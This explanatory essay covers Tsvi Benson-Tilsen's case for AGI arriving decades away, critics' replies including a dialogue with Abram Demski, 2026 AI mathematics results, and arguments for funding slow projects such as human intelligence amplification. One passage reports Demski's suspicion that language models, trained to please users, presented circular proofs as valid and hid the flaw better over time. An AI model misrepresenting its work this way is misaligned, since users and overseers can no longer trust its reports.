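# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's case for longer AGI timelines and human intelligence amplification

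## Why did Benson-Tilsen expect AGI to take decades?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a former researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems, including those more capable than their makers, pursue what their makers intend. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he earned a mathematics degree from Chicago, took leave from a doctorate in logic at Berkeley, and in June 2017 joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that took up alignment early. According to the Doom Debates podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he spent seven years there and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which works towards engineering the human germline, the DNA that parents pass to their children.

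In July 2023, Benson-Tilsen published the essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* under the handle TsviBT. Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text using an enormous body of human writing and then adjusted to answer questions and follow instructions. Many of the people Benson-Tilsen talked to had concluded from such systems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. Against the prevailing view, he argued that AGI probably would not come very soon, and that people who want to lower existential risk should work on projects that help if AGI is 20 or 50 years away, as well as on projects that help within 10.

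Benson-Tilsen's definition of AGI is more demanding than most uses of the term. He means an AI that has very large effects on the world in the same way humanity does, by working out how to work things out, applying those methods to a great many problems, and using the answers to build powerful artifacts. An AI could do many people's jobs without meeting this definition, and he has said that he would be surprised if AI did not eliminate some millions of jobs within ten years. He grants that a fairly narrow program could also threaten everyone without being an AGI in his sense, if it searched through arrangements of atoms and found a way to manufacture things with atomic precision.

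### The forecast

Benson-Tilsen is reluctant to give numbers because he thinks published probabilities hide the reasoning behind them and encourage people to copy one another. They also mix things he has a model of with things he doesn't, such as how many people will be doing original AGI research in fifteen years. In the 2023 post, he gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40% to 45% chance of arriving in the roughly 45 years after that. His median is around 2075, with a long tail after it.

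These figures are consistent with each other. The first window ends between 2033 and 2038 and the second between 2078 and 2083, so the two probabilities add up to 43% to 55%, or roughly even odds of AGI by about 2080. The other half covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. He mentions the collapse of civilisation, the possibility that AGI is extremely hard to make, and a "sliver" of a chance that people coordinate not to make it for a long time.

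His figures imply a hazard rate (the probability that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet) of between 0.2% and 1% a year in the first window and between 1.2% and 1.5% in the second. He gave two reasons for expecting the rate to rise. First, some ideas seemed to be missing, but he did not know how many, and the remainder might be only a couple of decades away. Second, researchers seemed "distracted" in 2023. If scaling up existing systems stopped producing results, some of them would return to basic questions, which is why he thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027. His near-term figure would have been even lower if he had not allowed for his whole model being wrong.

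Benson-Tilsen suggested that a proper model could start from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for a fixed number of events that must happen one after another, each arriving at random at the same average rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the average wait for AGI is 60 years. If a single insight is missing, the chance of having it within 12 years is 1 − e^(−12/60), or about 18%. If four insights are missing, each depending on the one before and taking 15 years on average, the average wait is still 60 years, but the chance of having them all within 12 years is about 1%. He suggested a mixture because he does not know how many insights are missing, and he would rescale the result according to how many people do original research over time.

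These estimates changed little in his later statements. Reviewing his essay around the turn of 2025, he wrote in its comments that he still basically thought all of it. In an exchange that mentions o3, OpenAI's reasoning model announced in December 2024, he put AGI by 2045 at about 20%. Spreading the probability in the second block of his 2023 forecast evenly over its years gives between 9% and 22% by 2045, so 20% is near the top of his earlier range. He added that a training run of 10^30 arithmetic operations, far larger than any at the time, would probably not produce AGI if algorithms had not advanced much by then.

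When asked on another occasion whether his timelines (his probability distribution over when AGI arrives) were still so long, he said that his median was "definitely at least after 2035". This is only a lower bound, a much weaker claim than "around 2075". He also clarified that he had meant his forecasts to assume that nobody pauses AGI research and that researchers keep dividing their effort roughly as they do now.

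### The conceptual view, and the arguments it answers

Benson-Tilsen's estimates rest on what he calls the "conceptual AGI" view, which holds that humanity will first make AGI by combining some set of significant ideas about intelligence. Examples of ideas this significant are probability distributions, search, universal computation and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network little by little to reduce its errors. He thinks such ideas depend largely on a few people with a gift for what he calls natural philosophy, and that many of them have to come in sequence because one insight makes the next thinkable.

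This alone doesn't imply a date, since all the necessary ideas might already be in print. His forecast also depends on the claim that some of them are still missing, which he makes "though not super strongly". He does not try to prove it in 2023. In most of the essay, he goes through the reasons people gave him for expecting AGI soon and considers whether each one shows that the ideas are already here.

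Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on AI and its risks, had offered one of the better reasons. Spending on computation for machine learning was growing about four times as fast as it had for most of the history of AI. Nobody knows how much computation AGI requires, but a period that runs through many orders of magnitude is more likely to cross the threshold than a period that runs through few. Benson-Tilsen accepts the inference, provided that every necessary input is growing. On the conceptual view one of them hardly is. More people work on AI than before, but they tend to think alike, and many of them scale up, apply or vary ideas that already exist. Adding people also does little for work that has to happen in sequence. (He notes that this was only part of Shulman's case.)

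Shulman then argued that with enough computation one could rerun evolution inside a computer until it produced a general intelligence, an idea that also appears in a well-known report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that this would work eventually, but he expects an actual attempt in the near future to produce "basically nothing", with the simulated creatures never getting far beyond what their designers built in. Simulating the physics in finer detail or searching many possible worlds for a fertile one could help, but both require far more computation. Designers could instead take shortcuts, but a shortcut that saves computation may also cut off a direction in which real evolution found something important. Evolution also seems to need a great deal of time for steps that happen one after another. Clever people could probably find a way around that too, but doing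 so would itself be conceptual progress.

Some people have a looser intuition that the old obstacles to AGI have fallen, so it could happen at any time. Benson-Tilsen replies that a bridge does not carry weight merely because nothing stops it from doing so; someone has to engineer it. He concedes that people in machine learning often build things that work without understanding them. He also takes seriously a counterexample from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, that animal breeders succeed while knowing almost nothing about the insides of animals. But breeders select among creatures that evolution has already optimised. Similarly, an experienced designer who trusts a rough sketch to work out is drawing on earlier designs that did. Benson-Tilsen argues that AGI researchers have no such earlier designs, because nobody has built anything like AGI. He would expect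 AGI substantially sooner if researchers were tinkering with digital copies of human brains.

Some people argue instead that so many groups are trying to build AGI that one of them will find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is kind of true, but that it doesn't change how much understanding is missing now. Using it as evidence that we already understand enough is a mistake, because it relies on discoveries that other people have yet to make.

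Some people name one last missing ingredient, such as memory, continual learning, self-play, or AI systems that do AI research. Benson-Tilsen responds that these are broad categories, so a research paper that delivers some version of an ingredient may deliver a weak one. For example, self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, produces unlimited training data of increasing difficulty. It made DeepMind's AlphaZero superhuman at board games, and in some broad sense it is also how evolution produced us. But he doubts that we already have most of the power of self-play, because evolution and children's play involve many more structural ideas than a game against one's own copy.

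Finally, Benson-Tilsen disputes a popular reading of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that only computing power matters. Sutton observed that general methods that make good use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. Benson-Tilsen replies that somebody still has to invent the general methods. The lesson is a reason to look for ideas about learning in general instead of hand-coding knowledge of chess or vision, but we can't infer from it how many such ideas remain to be found.

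If all these replies succeed, they show that several arguments for AGI soon are incomplete, but not that AGI is far away. Benson-Tilsen mostly doesn't claim that they show more than this.

### What fluent text is evidence of

Language models challenge this view because they seem to show that researchers have already found the ideas needed for AGI. Benson-Tilsen calls them scary and says they should shorten people's timelines somewhat, but his account of them implies that the change should be modest.

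Benson-Tilsen thinks a language model has partial concepts that stay fixed. It can combine them in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, within some range. But it does not rework them to fit a new setting as people do, so it cannot recognise or use new analogies beyond a boundary that people can go well past. Its concepts are also mostly "in the data", a phrase he admits is vague. More training adds more concepts, but the model gains little from each piece of data compared with a human learner. He also does not think it would help much to keep training the model after release by similar methods. People pick up a new analogy from a few examples, and he thinks this ability comes from machinery the models lack or have only weakly.

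Benson-Tilsen thinks many competent people find the models intelligent partly because of what he calls a broken inference. When a person says certain things about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, a listener can safely infer that the person would recognise the same structure elsewhere, could add or remove a property, and would have some sense of what would then be true. The right sentences are much weaker evidence of that intuitive grasp when they come from a language model, because developers optimise these systems for every task that is short, easy to score and rich in examples. Signs of understanding itself, as opposed to its products, take longer to appear and are harder to score. He suspects the same effect makes language models look more impressive than image generators, which he thinks are a comparable achievement, because we are much less used to machines and nature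 producing intricate prose than intricate pictures.

He also says that before 2020 or so, most people would have guessed that a machine able to write a decent essay must be generally intelligent. When such machines appeared, people rightly concluded that the machines had more general intelligence than they had expected. In his view, they should also have concluded that writing a decent essay takes less general intelligence than they had thought. Benson-Tilsen later illustrated this with search engines. Someone who forgot that people had written the pages would see a computer that could not produce a poem one year and could produce a very good one the next, after a few keystrokes. The computer would really have gained a capability, but this would be little evidence that it could write.

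When critics pressed him to say what his account ruled out, Benson-Tilsen named three things in the comments that he thought language models would probably not do in the next few years. The first was to come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians. The AI mathematics of 2026 now bears on this forecast. The second was to do insightful science on their own. The third was to match the models of the day after training on 300 times less data, though he later thought the figure should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000. He disliked making such predictions because, he complained, a system might find some uninteresting way to meet any criterion precise enough to bet on. For example, it might learn from the internal activity of a larger model that had been trained on all the data.

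### The restatements of 2025 and 2026

The fullest version of the argument comes from a written dialogue in July 2025, Tsvi's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. His partner was Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, whose stated odds of AGI by about 2030 were then even or better. Benson-Tilsen thought it less than 4% likely that what the leading AI companies were doing would lead to AGI by 2030. He said that he would also have disagreed with 15%, but would not have found it so strange. It was the confidence that he could not account for, and he set out his own reasoning in five steps:

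1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A given piece of silicon does not implement those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel is not by default a bridge. So, before one looks at the evidence, AGI is probably a rather long way off.
3. There is no strong body of evidence that we already have all or most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore take a fairly uninformed view of the date, shifted somewhat towards sooner.
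5. An uninformed view spreads probability over a long stretch of time, which is to say that it gives long timelines.

Benson-Tilsen's argument starts from a prior, a belief held before considering the evidence at issue. When Demski asked where the idea of something big and hard to discover came from, Benson-Tilsen replied, "Fundamentally it's priors." Benson-Tilsen supports the prior with comparisons. Vats of amino acids do not come alive, at least not without a very large universe and a very long wait. Evolution arrived at its ideas through an immensely rich search, in which each change to a brain was tested by how the whole animal fared over its lifetime. These comparisons make the belief reasonable, but they don't establish whether three ideas are missing or thirty.

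The second step starts from an undisputed premise but again depends on the prior, because "a long way off" follows only if people find such ideas slowly. He bases that on the history of ideas, in which most thinkers never have an idea of this size, a lucky one has one, and only "an epochal genius" has several. For the same reason, he expects AI tools to speed up the relevant research by less than a factor of two or so, however much they speed up what the companies already do.

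The third step relies on evidence, and the fourth and fifth follow from it fairly easily. The five steps support spreading the probability over a wide range of dates, but they don't determine the median, which could be 2045 or 2120. Benson-Tilsen bases his figure of 2075 on his sense of how difficult the problem is.

He therefore spends much of the dialogue defending the third step. He distinguishes between copying an idea and forming it for oneself, which he calls having it "originarily", whether or not someone else had it first. A small child, for example, mostly works out for itself what a chair is and attaches the word afterwards. He says that language models do not learn that way, and that when we ask whether AGI is near, we are asking about this ability.

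Benson-Tilsen sees no reason to believe that a model could learn to make discoveries from human writing, even given enough of it, though he calls this question a real crux. Mathematicians publish the proof but leave out the false starts, the combinations of ideas they discarded, and the small hunches that led them to discard those combinations. Most of the process of discovery is never written down, so a model has little to learn it from.

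He has another explanation for why AI abilities look so uneven compared with human ones. Evolution improved mental operations that take half a second, five minutes or five years, because all of them affect how an animal's life turns out. AI developers get most of their feedback from brief tasks and from small training runs used to plan large ones. The resulting systems should therefore be very good at whatever this feedback can improve, and patchy elsewhere.

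Benson-Tilsen uses two analogies to answer people who extrapolate the curve of AI progress. In the first, the number of horses pulling a carriage has gone from one to two to four to eight, and somebody concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon haul a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but only because people invented other technologies. He uses the second to answer Demski, who had compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the rise is alarming, but adds that a second dam upstream, which stands for the stock of human-made data, has recently opened all the way. Because it cannot open further, the recent speed of the rise is a poor guide to what comes next. Other dams may open too, and he does not claim to know how many there are or when they might open.

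By 2026 this had become the centre of his case. He now put it in terms of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle what is new, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill that people build up by using fluid intelligence. People write much of this knowledge down, and current models acquire most of their crystallized intelligence by copying what people wrote. They add to it from other sources, above all reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they benefit from speed, low cost and the ease of running many copies at once. So a model can perform well across a wide range of subjects while having little of the general ability that would produce such a range in a person. He uses these terms to make a claim about where the models' abilities came from, and has said that he finds the distinction itself neither very clear nor very useful.

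This argument rests on evidence and is easier to refute than the five steps. It offers an explanation for the rapid rise in capabilities, and it implies that models should be skilful roughly where human examples are plentiful but should lag in learning from little data and forming good new concepts. If this prediction holds, the rise is weak evidence that anyone has found what produces general intelligence. The argument doesn't give a date for AGI, but discounting the evidence that AGI will arrive soon leaves Benson-Tilsen close to his starting prior. He wrote in 2026 that a decade earlier he would have given AGI less than a 2% chance of arriving within the next five or ten years, and that he now gave it about 5%.

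## What have critics answered, and how has the argument fared by December 2026?

Most of Benson-Tilsen's critics agree with him that language models learn less efficiently than people and handle unfamiliar ideas worse. They doubt that fixing these weaknesses will take rare insights, or that anyone has to fix them before AI can improve itself.

One commenter on the 2023 essay argued that there can only be so many hard obstacles to AGI, because natural selection produced human intelligence while working blindly and under biological constraints that engineers don't face. The commenter added that language models show people can get past some of these obstacles in years. Benson-Tilsen agreed that evolution was inefficient but objected to calling it brute force, because the genome and the surrounding ecology already contain a lot of structure that guides the search. The commenter's argument limits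 how hard AGI can be, but only loosely. The commenter expected human designers to need "decades or centuries at the most", which is consistent with a median of 2075.

Raymond Arnold questioned whether forming new concepts is what matters. In an exchange that appears in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, he suggested that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very clever people do this faster, start with better building blocks, and search more efficiently for the useful ones. He thought models already had most of the tools of a moderately smart person, but didn't notice often enough when their own thinking had gone shallow and didn't persist enough with long plans. He thought more training on varied tasks could improve both.

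Benson-Tilsen replied that differences between people are a poor guide to what matters in human intelligence, because nearly every child has nearly all of it and uses it to construct a whole world of concepts. He also asked why Arnold believed that models had those tools, though this challenges Arnold's claim more than it answers it. Arnold's building blocks include blocks for making better blocks. If people make all their concepts this way, forming a new concept differs only in degree from combining old ones, and training may well close that gap. Benson-Tilsen's case depends on the gap being too wide for training to close.

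Another commenter once considered weak concept learning a big obstacle but no longer does, arguing that powerful new concepts are rare even among people and spread slowly. An AI that used existing concepts skilfully might therefore be able to improve itself, and could make up for its weakness later by testing new concepts in simulations and retraining on the ones that held up. Benson-Tilsen answers that a system can do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative, and that it then can't do much of the creative science that AGI requires.

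Benson-Tilsen used arithmetic to argue against the related idea that AI will automate the research. If one part of a job takes 50% of the time and two other parts take 25% each, cutting the first part to 1% of the original total nearly doubles the overall speed, but cutting it further to 0.1% does almost nothing. To keep speeding up research, AI would therefore have to speed up every part of it, including the arrival of really new ideas. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that better tools for the other parts leave the search for ideas as slow as before, which Abram Demski disputed.

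### The dialogue with Demski

Before his July 2025 dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Demski put the probability of AGI by about 2030 at 50% to 60%. He admitted that his estimates depended on whom he had talked to last. He thought in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen and in single-digit years after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo.

Demski began by saying that GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human writing. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

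Demski then argued that new training methods had already raised the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write in large quantities. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers moves it to what people can test, which may be far above what they can do. AI companies had made two such changes in about four years, and he expected more.

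Demski described how capable models might become with an idea from TJ, who had attended an earlier live debate. A model that has absorbed human knowledge and can reason in long chains might approach the "deductive closure" of that knowledge, which is everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. Demski thought such a model would beat every human expert at answering questions and would be dangerous even without creativity. He added an "inductive closure", which includes patterns that a model could infer from the facts. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues had shown a model only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because he thought the model had attached a label to mental elements it already had, which he didn't consider the hard part of acquiring a concept.

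Demski conceded that the models of the day were far below this ceiling. They explained category theory well but made basic mistakes when he asked about anything slightly outside the textbooks. When he asked them to prove a new theorem, they tended to assume what they were supposed to prove, and newer versions mostly made the error harder to spot. He suspected that developers had trained them to satisfy the user rather than admit failure. If so, the models understood valid proof well enough, and better training could bring out that understanding.

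Demski also cited the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much language as a person encounters. Entrants had roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen asked why this mattered, since current models were much better. Demski answered that he had once thought even this result impossible, and that the entrants had small budgets. This is a fair reason to doubt that the data gap is permanent, though it leaves most of the gap unexplained.

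Mateusz Bagiński, who had also attended the live debate, compared the exchange to whack-a-mole. Whenever Benson-Tilsen named a shortcoming of language models, Demski could suggest a remedy. But Bagiński argued that Demski should then expect further shortcomings that nobody had described yet, and that without a systematic understanding of intelligence he had no reason to think they would run out soon. Demski replied that AI developers can try again whenever they fail to fix a shortcoming. They also don't have to fix them all themselves, because an AI that is good enough at AI research could take over the work. Bagiński answered that unlimited retries might bring success eventually, but Demski's claim was about 2030. Bagiński's answer seems right, so Demski's forecast depends mainly on AI taking over the research in time.

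Benson-Tilsen was also puzzled that Demski expected AGI either within about five years or much later, instead of spreading the probability more evenly. Demski explained that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 3.55-fold a year and could not keep growing that fast much past 2028 or 2030, because the money would run out. If AGI had not arrived by then, progress would slow, and he would also have some evidence against the whole approach. But he thought that even 568 times as much computation by July 2030 would give at most a 10% chance of AGI if nothing else changed.

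The rest had to come from better methods. Demski counted about one major new training method every two years, so companies had time to find only one or two before AI assistants would have to contribute major innovations themselves. After working through this, he lowered his estimate to "something like 30%".

Demski still had one strong argument, which was that AI research suffers from a huge delay between having an idea and building it. A professor's design for a mind might take generations of graduate students 30 years to implement. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could try every untried idea and combine the ones that worked, even if the AI contributed no ideas of its own. Benson-Tilsen thought a short forecast needed evidence both that AGI was close and that the companies were making the relevant kind of progress, and he had heard little for either. Demski's scenario requires that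 the missing ideas already exist or would come quickly once experiments are fast, and neither of them could show whether that was true.

In the comments, Benson-Tilsen put the probability of AGI by 2030 at around 0.5% or 1%. He said he would struggle to find anything to discuss with someone who said 10%, but he thought he and someone who said about 25% should be able to identify a disagreement.

### What would have surprised him

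Cole Wyeth, who also doubted short timelines, thought Benson-Tilsen had focused on the wrong weakness of current AI. Claude made terrible decisions running a vending-machine business, and language models still struggled to finish a Pokémon game without help. Wyeth said that competent action in such tasks would convince him that timelines were short, and in the discussion that followed, the standard became completing realistic software tasks longer than 8 to 16 hours. Benson-Tilsen did not adopt this argument. He would not be very surprised if self-driving cars and other robots soon worked, or if AI took over running vending machines and some customer-service jobs.

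Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The forecast covers tasks that need little new thinking and have results that are easy to check, and the tasks AI can do reliably are far shorter. Benson-Tilsen had never predicted that AI would lack this kind of ability, and he had said to expect very impressive results on "highly algebraic" problems, where most of the difficulty lies in working things out after somebody has supplied the right concepts.

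He would be surprised by a model that produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them. An isolated success would not count, because even a short program that printed random definitions in topology would probably hit on something new and useful. But he said it would be "pretty crazy" if a language model had been the first to arrive at one of the standard notions of curvature. Prompted by another commenter, he granted that AI might soon form some concepts in an impoverished way, but he still did not expect many good ones.

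He gave less weight to his test of whether a system could match current models with far less human data. If a system matched GPT-4 after training on only ten times what a well-read person reads, he would find it "really weird and confusing" but would shorten his timelines only somewhat.

Kaarel Hänni proposed the most precise test, which is whether a system that has never seen human mathematics can solve competition problems stated in the bare axioms of set theory. Benson-Tilsen agreed that success would be really crazy to see, because the system would have to reinvent most of the definitions people use. He was less sure about a smaller version in which the system only has to prove Cantor's theorem, that no set can be paired off one-to-one with the set of all its subsets, because one theorem might need few new concepts. But by July 2025 he gave "Cantor's Diagonal from scratch" as an example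 of what would really shorten his timelines.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Benson-Tilsen that he would persuade more people if he stated tests that someone else could judge, and found his attempts to do so still too vague. Benson-Tilsen replied that people rely all the time on judgements they couldn't turn into a bet, such as whether a defendant acted with intent. He also thought that tests precise enough to bet on tend to be ones AI can pass without general intelligence.

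This reply has some merit, but it gives Benson-Tilsen a lot of room to avoid being proved wrong. He once said he would be surprised if a model trained without any mention of angular momentum could learn to answer questions about it from a few examples. When a commenter expected that reasoning models could do roughly this, he wrote that he would not be very surprised after all and that his example had been confused. Demski worried that "creativity" would keep shrinking to whatever AI could not yet do. That complaint is fair for new concepts, where Benson-Tilsen is in effect the judge, but not for the data test or Hänni's test, which anyone could run and which could clearly prove him wrong.

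### The results of 2026

In July, according to the forum post *hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best models of 2025 had reached gold-medal level but failed the hardest problem. Benson-Tilsen could call competition problems algebraic, because contestants can solve them with concepts they already know.

That is harder to say of a research problem that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved. The problem, which Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed in 1966, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Since 1935, people working on such sets had turned the question into one about probability. The model's proof skips that step and uses a function number theorists had long known. Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, compared the proof to a chess opening that human taste had overlooked. Terence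 Tao said it brought out a closer connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit. Lichtman, Tao and several others then used the method to prove further conjectures. By one account, Lichtman would still call the proof clever but not original.

The proof is evidence against Benson-Tilsen's expectation that language models would not do insightful science on their own within a few years. People chose the problem, but the model found its first proof in an autonomous run. The result also supports Demski's guess that the bad proofs of 2025 came from poor training rather than an inability to reason.

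The case supports Arnold more than Benson-Tilsen on the question of new concepts. The ingredients were old, yet mathematicians learned something from the combination and built on it. But this is only one case, and Benson-Tilsen had asked for many concepts, produced about as often as a human scientist does. The number of theorems proved in 2026 doesn't measure how often AI produces such concepts. When someone asked on a forum whether AI solutions to earlier Erdős problems should change minds about AGI, one reply quoted Benson-Tilsen's essay in defense of his position and answered "Very little / hard to evaluate". It added that mathematicians taking lots of concepts from AI reasoning would be alarming, but that this too might prove to be a poor test, which makes the position difficult to refute with mathematics.

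The tests whose results would be harder to dispute remain unresolved. The Olympiad systems had learned from a lot of human mathematics, so their scores don't bear on Hänni's proposal. No one has matched a leading model using a thousandth as much human data.

His account of where AI should improve fastest has held up better. Redwood Research expects such large gains on software tasks of the kind he said developers' feedback would favour. That fits his explanation of why AI abilities are uneven, but it doesn't show that progress on less measurable work will be slow.

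Benson-Tilsen's latest known statement on when AGI will arrive dates from before autumn 2026. His disagreement with Demski may be settled sooner than most of his own tests, because Demski thinks AI could take over much of AI research before 2030. Benson-Tilsen thinks the research that leads to AGI needs ideas that current methods are unlikely to produce by then.

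## Why back plans that take decades if AGI may come first?

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that people who want to lower existential risk would still be neglecting slow projects even if his forecast is wrong and AGI will probably arrive within ten years.

Nobody has time to compare every possible project, so funders and researchers tend to back the few that look best to them. If they all believe that AGI will come within ten years, they will all choose projects that would help within ten years, and a project that would help in 30 years will get no support. Even if they are right about AGI, the overall allocation may be wrong because each funder decided without checking what the others were already funding.

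To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten funders have equal amounts to give. They agree that there is a 70% chance of early AGI, in which case only fast projects help, and a 30% chance of late AGI, in which case only slow projects help. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the money adds the same benefit. If x funders back fast projects, the expected benefit is 0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln(10 − x), which is highest when x = 7. At that point a little more money does equal good on either side (0.7/7 = 0.3/3). But if each funder looks only at the odds, all ten will back fast projects. The formula makes that split infinitely bad. Adding 1 inside each logarithm avoids this and only moves the best split to 7.4 and 2.6.

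Benson-Tilsen adds that the neglect of slow projects is self-reinforcing. People don't propose them because they don't expect funding, and funders who see no good slow proposals don't mind, because they expect AGI soon. He has said that when he proposes a decades-long plan, nearly everyone turns it down because they expect AGI to come first. In 2026 he asked whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation, or the third working to speed up human intelligence amplification (HIA), the use of technology to raise human cognitive ability.

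The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that real funders are anywhere near 10 to 0, and those headcounts are incomplete. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, suspects that people working on AI safety are betting too heavily on early AI, but he admits that it is hard to know everything they are doing. One reader replied that they don't hedge well against early AI either. According to this reader, they do a lot of alignment research but very little to delay AGI, and they study other problems without asking how anyone would solve them in time.

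The illustration also leaves out future funders. If AGI comes late, people will have had decades more to prepare for it, so work done for that case today may add little to the total. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the following 50. His first model multiplies three ratios, using median guesses from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They guessed that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work on early AI would be 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. The product is 3.3, so by these guesses extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI.

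His second model assumed that work done now attracts more work later, in proportion to how much a problem has already received. The late problem had received about three times as much work as the early one, so the value of work on early AI relative to late AI rises to 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Work on late AI is then about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions. He concluded that neither kind of work is orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and he leaned towards doing more work on early AI, which was unfashionable at the time.

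The factor of ten in the first model rests on the assumption that later labour can replace present labour. That is reasonable for research that more people could do faster, but wrong for a plan that has to wait for children to grow up or for discoveries that come one after another. If such a plan starts ten years late, it finishes ten years late, however much money people have by then.

### What an earlier start is worth

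Benson-Tilsen had put a value on starting such a plan earlier in 2022, in *The benefit of intervening sooner*. He imagines a plan that prevents AGI from destroying the world if people complete it before AGI arrives. Starting it in s₁ years instead of s₂ makes a difference only if AGI arrives between the two possible completion dates. If the plan takes t years, those dates are t + s₁ and t + s₂. Averaging over how long the plan might take, the reduction in the probability of ruin is:

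∫₀^∞ f(t) [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt

Here f(t) is the probability density for the plan taking t years, and F(y) is the probability that AGI has caused ruin by year y. In the simplest case, there is a 1% chance of ruin arriving in each of the next 100 years. Each year cut from the plan then lowers the risk by one percentage point times the chance that the plan takes less than about 100 years.

The model assumes that ruin is certain without the plan, and that the plan and the arrival of AGI don't affect each other. Benson-Tilsen says he chose these assumptions to simplify the analysis and that they aren't necessarily realistic. The first inflates the plan's estimated benefit. The second could bias the estimate either way, since work on human intelligence amplification might weaken the motive for building AGI or help people build it.

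In his main example, the plan is to develop HIA and have the amplified people solve alignment. For 20 years after the method exists they have no chance of doing so. They then have to get through ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average, so the whole wait averages 40 years. With a constant hazard rate p, and writing L for −ln(1 − p), the integral becomes:

(e^(−L·s₁) − e^(−L·s₂)) × e^(−20L) × (1 + 2L)^(−10)

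The first factor is the chance that AGI arrives between the two starting dates. The product of the other two is the chance that a plan, once started, finishes before AGI arrives.

Benson-Tilsen assumed an annual hazard rate of 5%, which puts the median arrival of AGI less than 14 years away. He calculated that having the method in 5 years instead of 10 would then lower the risk of ruin by a little over 2 percentage points, and having it in 10 instead of 20 would lower it by about 3. In 2026 he gave a simpler example, in which something saves the world in year 40 instead of year 50. If the annual hazard rate is p, the gain is (1 − p)^40 − (1 − p)^50, which is about 5 percentage points at a rate of 5% and 1 point at 10%.

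| Hazard rate | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Gain from starting the 2022 plan in 5 years, not 10 (percentage points) | Gain from rescue in year 40, not 50 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| 5% | 40% | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 65% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Benson-Tilsen published three of the gains in the table: the one for the 2022 plan at 5% and those for the later rescue at 5% and 10%. The rest are new calculations from his formulas.

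The gain falls so steeply because an earlier start helps only if AGI would have arrived around year 45 or 50, when the 2022 plan finishes. A higher hazard rate makes such a late arrival much less likely. At a hazard rate of 5%, the plan, once started, has a 13.5% chance of finishing before AGI. At 20%, the chance is 0.03%.

A constant hazard rate therefore makes slow plans look worse than they should to many people who expect AGI soon, because it uses one number for both the next decade and the middle of the century. Consider someone who thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be 20% or 3%. That person gives AGI a 58% chance of arriving within ten years, yet the five-year head start is still worth 1.8 points. A constant rate with the same 58% chance would make it worth only 0.8. Beliefs of this shape are common. In a forecast that Ord cited in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to match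 top experts at nearly everything by 2030 as his median, but he left more than a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. (His group, the AI Futures Project, has since shortened its forecasts.)

But the gain stops rising once timelines are long enough. At the mid-century hazard rates implied by Benson-Tilsen's 2023 forecast (1.2% to 1.5%), the five-year head start is worth about 3.5 points, slightly less than at 3%, because AGI is less likely to arrive during those five years.

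Benson-Tilsen says his figures need to be lowered to account for the chance that the amplified people never solve alignment and the chance that AGI wouldn't have caused ruin anyway. He also grants that it might be impossible to speed up such a plan by five years. If each of these three doubts has a 50% chance of being right, 2.4 points shrink to 0.3. That may still be worth a lot of money, since Ord equates a 1% chance of extinction with about 80 million expected deaths.

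### A pause needs a way out

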